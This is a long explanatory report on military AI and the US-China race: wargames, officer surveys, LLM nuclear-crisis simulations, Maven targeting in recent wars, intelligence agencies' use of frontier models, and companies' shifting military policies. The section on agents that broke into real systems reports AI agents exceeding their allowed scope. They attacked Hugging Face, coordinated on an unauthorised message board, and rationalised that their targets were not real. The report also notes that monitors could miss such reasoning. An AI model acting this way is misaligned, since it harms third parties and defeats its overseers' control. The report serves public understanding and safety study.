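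After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a further agreement, on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would affect every target that software selects, while the second would change very little because people already order major operations. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower and clearer commitment that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

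An incident channel could keep a state from mistaking a runaway AI program or an accidental cyberattack for a deliberate attack, which reduces the danger of escalation. It does much less to ease the fear that a rival's lead will become decisive, because neither side has promised to limit its models or let the other inspect them. An agreement to do so would be hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members would make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Such rules could help identify an AI weapon, but a general-purpose model in a company's data centre would still look civilian.

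Competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

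## What exercises with officials and surveys of officers show

A few officials with poor information and little time would decide whether to attack a rival's AI programme or bargain over it. To learn how such officials might reason, RAND has presented officials and analysts with invented crises about AGI. It uses a format called "The Day After", which it had earlier applied to nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a version that researchers ran six times in 1995, about information attacks during a conflict between Iran and the United States.

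### RAND's "Infinite Potential" series

In the sessions described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), ten to sixteen players usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet secretaries and agency heads who advise the president in a security crisis. They hear a briefing on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options that a fictional staff has prepared, and recommend a course of action. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again. Apart from the crisis, the world stays much as it is today. A session lasts two hours, and players don't have to prepare.

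By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. Rich Girven, who works on the series, says these totalled more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per player per session, that is about 700 participants, or fewer if some people played more than once. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations. Girven says the exercises are meant to help officials prepare rather than to predict events. The researchers want to know what information and plans officials would wish they had, so they describe needs and disagreements and rarely report how many players favoured each option.

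### Two Moonshots

The scenario closest to a race for AGI is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe its two turns:

1. US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months.
2. A leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the US government for direct support.

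Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They often recommended investing capital in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving the companies sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about what China would gain by reaching AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first state to build AGI would have a lasting advantage.

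Players' recommendations depended largely on whether they expected a first-mover advantage. Those who did wanted an aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. How each player defined AGI also mattered, because it affected how much time they thought they had.

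This supports Karl Mueller's point that beliefs about AGI could matter more than what it can do. The players all had the same briefing but reached opposite conclusions about China. However, the discussions can't show which belief came first. A player who already wanted to confront China might have found it convenient to believe in a first-mover advantage.

The scenario also removes a doubt that real officials would have about whether China is racing to build AGI. China's published plans mention AGI only in mild terms, but the players' own intelligence agencies tell them that China has committed to a crash programme. The programme's budget is not extraordinary, at about half of what Cameron Stanley said private firms spent on AI infrastructure in 2025, so the alarming part is the deadline. The second turn is easier to believe, because Sam Altman asked for public money in 2017.

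### An attack that nobody ordered

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. It begins with a cyberattack that hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls, which have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

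In the first turn, players mostly wanted to know whether China had carried out the attack. If it had, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a runaway AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The government could not easily do both, so a wrong guess in the first hours could have started a confrontation with the country whose help the United States most needed.

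Once they knew the cause, all four groups wanted to strike back at the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also said that cooperation with China would be vital and that a back channel prepared in advance would help. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 has a similar purpose.

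These results are evidence of what officials would need in such a crisis, but not of how likely they think one is. Smith and colleagues emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large. RAND funds the series partly with gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also support work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

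Most of the players were not officials. By RAND's count, 17 of the 50 people in the four sessions were current or former government principals or staff, and 11 of those 17 played in the same session. In another session, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. RAND also looked for people who worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so the officials who took part had probably thought about AI more than most of their colleagues.

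RAND has used the same format for dangers other than a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. Players again disagreed about the technology itself, this time over whether AI was a "game changer" for biological threats or only made existing ones worse.

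### Other games

Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, provides more direct evidence on preventive attack. Four teams typically play the roles of technology companies and of governments such as the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that companies generally ended up racing, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI.

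That is worrying, but real leaders would have much more reason to hesitate than players, who don't risk their own cities when they order a strike and may be curious to see what happens. Still, the game shows that people can persuade themselves to attack within a few hours of play, without anyone telling them to.

Governments have mostly rehearsed dangers nearer than AGI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed. The officials could not assess the model independently and had to rely on what its developer told them, much like the Americans who had to judge a company's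 claim to have built AGI. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model for anyone to download, and the officials lost what influence they had.

In a US Army exercise that Breaking Defense covered, executives from 14 technology companies and staff from Cyber Command faced a cyber war set in 2027, in which an adversary's AI adapted its attacks faster than human defenders could respond. Brandon Pugh, the army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether the situation should determine how much humans are involved, since commanders might accept more risk in war than in peacetime. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes another cyber defence exercise, a tabletop on 21 July 2026 in which members of two House committees took part. In the spring of 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a day of broader discussions, which informed *AI National Security Scenarios*.

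### What officers say about trusting AI

Surveys reach people who would never sit on the Principals Committee but would have to use the technology. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where the armed forces educate many of their future generals and admirals. He asked them to imagine that the army adopted a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally strong opponent. He randomly varied nine features, such as how precise the technology was, how many civilians it killed and who regulated it. Each officer rated nine combinations of these features from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust").

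Lushenko converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral. Trust averaged 0.68 when people and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous, so the officers slightly trusted even fully autonomous systems. One nevertheless commented, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian casualties.

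Lushenko predicted that officers would trust AI more when an adversary such as China or Russia also used it, but this made no clear difference. This result is the most relevant one to the idea of an AI race, and it does not support the view that competition by itself makes officers more confident in AI. Officers might still want a system because China has it, even if they don't trust it.

Lushenko ran the survey in October 2023, before the models that officers use today existed. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, apparently about the same survey, he reported nearly a hundred usable responses and said that the sample did not represent the US military. He wanted to study trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a war, but he asked about a technology used by army units. He argues that officers probably judge AI by similar standards at every level. That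 may be true of precision, but the meaning of "precision" is less clear when the AI is advising on whether to go to war.

A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested how soldiers respond to advice from a replica of an AI system that the military uses to help choose targets. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel were generally reluctant to accept the system's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This is the opposite of "automation bias", the habit of deferring to a machine, which many people fear. The reluctance weakened when the system explained its recommendations.

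A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post about the study, was unconvinced, pointing out that the paper itself cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some of an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Both findings could be true, because people who know that researchers are watching may take more care than people with thousands of targets to review, and a hypothetical strike involves no pressure from a commander.

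In May 2025, researchers gave 236 West Point cadets a hypothetical target to identify with help from an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Michael Horowitz, who had co-written the earlier survey of the public, told Defense One that the results suggested training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military.

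An Australian Army Research Centre project recorded what people did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. Its results suggest that people may sometimes give no weight to an AI tool's data, contrary to what most researchers in the field assume. An officer can therefore call a system trustworthy and still ignore it.

These four studies are about tools that help someone find or hit a target, not about AGI. They are useful evidence of how quickly armed forces will adopt AI, but they do not show whether officers expect AGI to decide wars or would advise a president to race for it.

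### One military argument about AGI

Some professional military writing addresses AGI directly. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by Marine Corps University Press in February 2026, Ben Zweibelson argues that AGI will probably arrive within a decade and will be an even greater weapon than the atomic bomb. He thinks AGI could change even the supposedly fixed "nature" of war, because a machine might come to understand war in ways its makers could not follow.

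He divides opinion into three "tribes". "Boomers" think progress will stall or that people will always stay in control, "doomers" expect a catastrophe, and "groomers" believe careful preparation can bring enormous benefits. He also describes a "phantasmal war", in which AGI systems destroy a society's cohesion and shared sense of reality instead of bombing it. In his opening story, the United States and China both build AGI. The American system takes control of national defence in 2030, the Chinese one responds, and within hours the two systems have destroyed nearly all advanced technology, with neither country sure who won.

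Much of Zweibelson's argument depends on treating AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. This lets him move directly from a machine that can write a good doctoral thesis to one that can write a million in an hour and turn the knowledge into weapons. He says little about the factories, tests and countermeasures that would slow this down. He also misreports a 2012–13 poll of AI experts, saying that one in three believed AI would harm or eliminate humanity. The experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three on average.

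His advice also fits poorly with his story. He wants the "Free World" to win the AGI race and avoid the dangers any winner would face, but in the story the race itself leads to disaster. Still, the essay shows how a military writer can accept the most alarming forecasts and conclude that his side should race anyway.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, written for the Army War College in August, Pfaff (2026) argues that armed forces should worry less about how reliable a model is in isolation and more about how well people and machines work together under uncertainty. The surveys measure something closer to the second concern.

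### Language models as national leaders

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues also had five language models run invented nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their finding that all the models were prone to sudden and unpredictable escalation. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

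*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. Three models played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one, from a ladder of 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. For three of the ladder's upper levels, the table gives the share of games in which each model reached that level.

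| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from small samples. Each model played 14 times, counting the game against its own copy as two, so 7% is a single case. In both of GPT-5.2's cases of all-out war, the model chose a lower level of escalation, and a random accident built into the simulation raised it to all-out war. Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games but in every game with a time limit.

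The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Payne suggests that their training may make concessions hard to learn, or that they treat any concession as fatal to their reputation. The game's design may also have contributed, since every contest had a winner and giving ground moved a player closer to defeat. Real governments often prefer a settlement in which neither side clearly wins.

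*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reports much less alarming results. It posed 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the countries and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. A version of Gemini recommended actual use most often, 1.9% of the time.

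The results differ partly because Payne's models had many chances to use a nuclear weapon in each game, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 1.9% chance of using one on each turn would do so at least once in about 26% of such games. Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of games, so the rest of the difference probably comes from the pressure of the game, the deadlines and differences between the models.

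The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time in just 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

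These simulations are poor evidence of what human leaders would do, and none of the models tested is an established AGI. They are more useful as a test of the advice models give. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but staff could still use a language model to draft the options a leader sees. An adviser who asked the model only once would not know whether asking again would produce a different recommendation.

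## What AI has done so far in war, intelligence and cyber operations

Armed forces have used AI to choose targets in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and these wars are firmer evidence than any simulation. The best-documented system is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence on one map and helps officers decide what to strike. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took its place.

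The Pentagon was collecting far more video and imagery than its analysts could look at. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent 97% of their time putting data together and 3% analysing it.

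### From sensor to strike

Target planning normally involves six groups of people, according to Defense One. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to hit. A specialist matches targets with weapons, a lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes, planners write a war plan, and operations staff turn it into orders. Maven speeds up some of this work. CSIS pieced together how it does so from Palantir's documents, public demonstrations and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*:

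1. Satellites, drones, radars and other sources send in data. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
4. The software shows the target on a shared map, along with friendly forces and civilians in the area.
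5. It proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, and users compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. An officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same system.

None of these steps needs a large language model, but Palantir began bringing one, Anthropic's Claude, to classified networks in late 2024. Analysts can ask Claude questions in ordinary English, and it can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

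Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. But they choose mostly from what the software shows them, so the quality of that output affects every later step.

### How much faster is it?

| What changed | Before Maven | With Maven | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in a targeting cell | More than 2,000, in Iraq in 2003 | About 20 | Army exercises in 2023–24 |
| Software systems needed to find and strike a target | Eight or nine | One | Cameron Stanley, March 2026 |
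| Time for some planning tasks | Hours, sometimes days | Seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, March 2026 |
| Targets hit in the first 24 hours of a war | About a tenth as many | More than 1,000, in Iran | CSIS |

The staffing figure is the most impressive. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used 1% as many staff as the 2003 cell, which many people consider the most efficient in American history, and matched its performance. That is a hundredfold gain per person, well above Krepinevich's tenfold threshold. But the 2003 cell was fighting a war and the corps was holding an exercise, so the comparison shows only what a small team can do when nobody is trying to deceive it or jam its radios.

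The figure in the last row is harder to believe. Cooper described the opening of the Iran campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). American forces planned the 2003 assault without Maven, so the gain over their own record looks closer to twofold than tenfold. CSIS doesn't show how it calculated its figure and may be counting something else, such as the targets a staff can process in a day. In any case, planners can prepare the targets for an opening day months in advance.

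Speeding up one task also does not make the whole organisation faster. The armed forces plan each day's flights on a 72-hour schedule that is decades old, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. If software cuts a two-hour task in that schedule to a few seconds, the total shrinks by less than 3%. CSET thinks AI could allow the military to rethink the schedule. It found the main obstacle was access to data, not software, because individual units keep much of the necessary information in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets in their own formats.

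The reorganisation may have started. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley said these users were rebuilding their own procedures around the software, the kind of change Krepinevich's definition requires, but he offered no measurements. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

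### Iran and Venezuela

In March, during the campaign against Iran, Cooper credited AI with speeding up his command's work, but DefenseScoop noted that he did not name a system. Six months later, Stanley said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven had identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

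Sources told the *Washington Post* that Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*). They also said that using the two together was reducing Iran's ability to strike back. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance (Al-Monitor, 2026).

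Outsiders can't check how much of this was due to AI, but the pace fell by more than a third while more and more people were using Maven. Central Command had counted 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day, or about 460 a day. The other 7,500 took 26 days, or about 290 a day. The drop suggests that something other than finding targets had become the limit, possibly the supply of weapons, the number of targets worth hitting or a political decision. Stanley said that the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chains, and that he did not know whether they could support such a campaign for months or years.

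AI probably made the campaign faster, but it is much less clear that it changed the result, because the United States had overwhelming air superiority over Iran with or without AI, as it had over Iraq in 1991 and 2003. The best evidence of a larger effect is the claim about Iran's ability to strike back. The claim is plausible, since destroying a mobile missile launcher depends on reaching it before it moves or fires. But it comes from unnamed sources during the war, and Iran still hit data centres in the Gulf.

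American forces also reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in early 2026. CSIS says only that they used it through an unspecified Palantir system. Without knowing what the model did, nobody can say whether the raid's success depended on it.

### Accuracy and civilian deaths

Civilian harm in Somalia rose after American forces introduced Maven there in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Shabibi was testing the claim, often made by supporters of AI targeting, that it is more accurate as well as faster. He saw no evidence that the software had reduced the harm.

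Maven may not have caused the increase. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and American forces then struck much more often. The number of strikes elsewhere that relied on Maven is still secret, so it is hard to separate the software's effect from that of the new rules. But the burden of proof is on those who say the software protects civilians, and so far they have published little evidence.

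Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 American raid on the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. While most of the surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. By Shabibi's account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people inside, and its faster warning left the commander less time to find out who they were.

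On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The *New York Times* reported that American investigators had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't establish whether software proposed the target or whether an analyst relied on an outdated record, which could happen with or without AI.

### Gaza

Israel's former military chief Aviv Kochavi said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas the army had previously found about 50 there in a year. That is more than 700 times the old rate. An army can raise the number by lowering its standard for what counts as a target, so the figure measures how many targets the system produced more than how well it chose them.

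The most detailed journalism is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in *+972 Magazine*. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about a program called Lavender, which had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the war that began in October 2023. They said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. At that error rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people by mistake. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

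If the officers are right, AI increased the scale of the bombing because the army no longer ran out of people to target. But AI did not bring a quick victory. After two years and some of the heaviest bombing of any city since the Second World War, Hamas could still negotiate a ceasefire.

### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a better test, since both sides are capable and both use AI. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in 2023 that his company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, a claim with obvious commercial value. Independent evidence is stronger for a more modest use of AI, steering small drones over the last stretch of their flight. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can recognise its target can keep flying towards it without the link.

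Kateryna Bondar estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. On average, a unit would then need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. This gain in military effectiveness is a little short of Krepinevich's factor of ten, and it comes from a cheap program that runs on the drone itself.

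Russia developed similar drones, and by the end of 2025 neither its army nor Ukraine's had used them to make a decisive advance. Drones of all kinds have made movement near the front so dangerous that AI may have helped to keep the war static. Fearon predicted something close to this when he argued that robots would favour the defender. It also suggests that the large advantage American forces had in Iran depended heavily on who they were fighting.

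### The CIA and NSA

Intelligence agencies publish less than armies do, so most of the evidence about their use of AI comes from speeches and leaks. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that he plans for AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgments, edit text and check drafts against the agency's standards, and that he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

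This schedule is cautious for an organisation that Ellis said needed to master AI, given that companies already run large teams of AI agents. William Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, an article in the agency's journal, that without change American intelligence could become obsolete "before it knows it". Neither he nor Ellis offers evidence that AI has made the agency's judgments more accurate. That would be difficult to measure even with full access, because analysts often don't learn for years whether they were right.

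The CIA has also reorganised. In July its director, John Ratcliffe, made offensive cyber work a core mission and cited operations in Venezuela and the Middle East as examples of what technology could do, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026).

A frontier model could make the most difference in cyber operations. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, was using Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given this model to only about 40 organisations because it was so good at finding ways into computer systems. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using it, but most of the other organisations were searching their own networks for weaknesses.

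The *Financial Times* reported in June that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. According to Tom's Hardware, the newspaper's sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into Chinese or Iranian networks but did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations. *Small Wars Journal* (2026) also describes offensive use as unconfirmed.

Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official later told *The Economist*'s defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the agency's own testers had been using Mythos to check internal networks. The correction matters because authorised testers may start with access and knowledge that a foreign spy would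 have to obtain first. But if even part of Warner's account is accurate, the test still revealed weaknesses in those networks.

That month some NSA analysts lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House restricted its export. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by August the agency wanted access to every company's models and had taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. The agency evidently values these models, but it is unknown whether it has used them to learn secrets it could not have obtained before.

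### Agents that broke into real systems

The clearest public evidence of what AI can do in cyber operations comes from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

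In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. At first it saw the incidents largely as operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had explained away signs that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, and one model stopped after identifying the systems as real.

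These incidents show that AI agents can break into working systems without a person guiding each step. The victims were mostly ordinary companies, so the incidents are not evidence that agents could defeat a well-guarded military network. Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned in June that frontier models could change cyber threats within months.

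These incidents also show how little the owners knew. One of Anthropic's took place in January, but the company didn't find it until August, after its first search had missed it. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this serious. In a later simulation of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did better, but a commander would not accept a weapon that attacked the wrong target in 30% of tests.

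Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. An intelligence agency using the model offensively would give it that instruction, and might well want the safeguards against hacking removed. An agent that went beyond its target could then hit a hospital or a neutral country, and the victim might mistake this for a deliberate attack.

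### How long does a lead last?

A state that leads in AI benefits only until others match it. A rough measure of that time is how far the best closed models are ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. The best American open model was about six months behind. In cybersecurity the gap is wider, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* from October.

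The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, about sixteen times as long as the general gap in AI. This is evidence against the idea that the first state to reach AGI would have years to exploit it. But the figures leave out several factors, most of which make the real lead longer.

Companies do not release their best models immediately. The NSA was apparently using Mythos Preview when the public could not. If the leading company finished a model four months before releasing it, and its rival released each model as soon as it was finished, a three-month gap between their public models would mean a real gap of seven months. Chinese companies may also hold models back, which would make the real gap smaller.

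Computing power also matters. If two states have the same model, the one that can run ten times as many copies has an advantage. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents at once, and a state short of chips could not run as many. The Pentagon is also short of secure computing power. James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September that it could not train models on secret data in commercial data centres and did not have enough secure ones.

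Skill in using AI may be the hardest thing to copy. Anyone can download a model such as Kimi, but not Maven's connections to sensors and weapons or the habits of its 100,000 users. The Pentagon has been working on Maven since 2017. A rival with an equally good model might need years to build something similar, or might do it faster because it can see what worked, an advantage Germany had with tanks.

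A lead of the same length could also become more valuable as progress speeds up. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI research is now moving 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI's help. If so, a three-month lead contains about as much progress as five months did before. But a rival that steals the model's weights closes the gap in a day, however far behind it was on benchmarks.

### From Maven to AGI

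These cases suggest that AI has made fighting much faster and some weapons moderately more accurate, but in none of them did it clearly change the outcome. They do not show whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, because Iran, Hamas and Venezuela had no nuclear weapons, and Russia can still destroy any city it chooses despite Ukraine's drones.

Some of these limits might not apply to AGI. People still confirm Maven's detections, clean up its data and redesign the procedures around it, and a system with human abilities could do much of this itself. Millions of copies working without rest could easily handle the spreadsheets that were an obstacle in CSET's case studies. An AGI might also plan a whole campaign, whereas Maven mostly speeds up tasks officers already knew how to do.

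Weapons supply would still be a limit. A staff that can find 1,000 targets a day needs 1,000 weapons a day to hit them, and factories took longer to supply weapons than forces using Maven took to fire them. There is also little reason to expect AI to become easier to control. Anthropic reports that monitoring gets harder as models advance, and one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

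## How military customers change what AI companies build and permit

The American armed forces get their most capable AI models from companies that sell mainly to civilians and set their own rules for customers. Before 2024, several of those companies prohibited most military work. OpenAI and Google have since dropped their published bans, while Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits and ended up in court with the Pentagon.

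### How the companies relaxed their rules

After its employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted that promise from its AI principles in February 2025. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024, though it still told users not to develop weapons. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024.

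Anthropic loosened its rules too. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which Claude would choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

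In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The published bans had gone by then, so these contracts did not cause their removal. The companies wanted the work, and some of their executives had come to believe that democracies had to lead in AI.

### Anthropic's last two limits

In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had never considered, so a programme could be legal and still go too far. He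 offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

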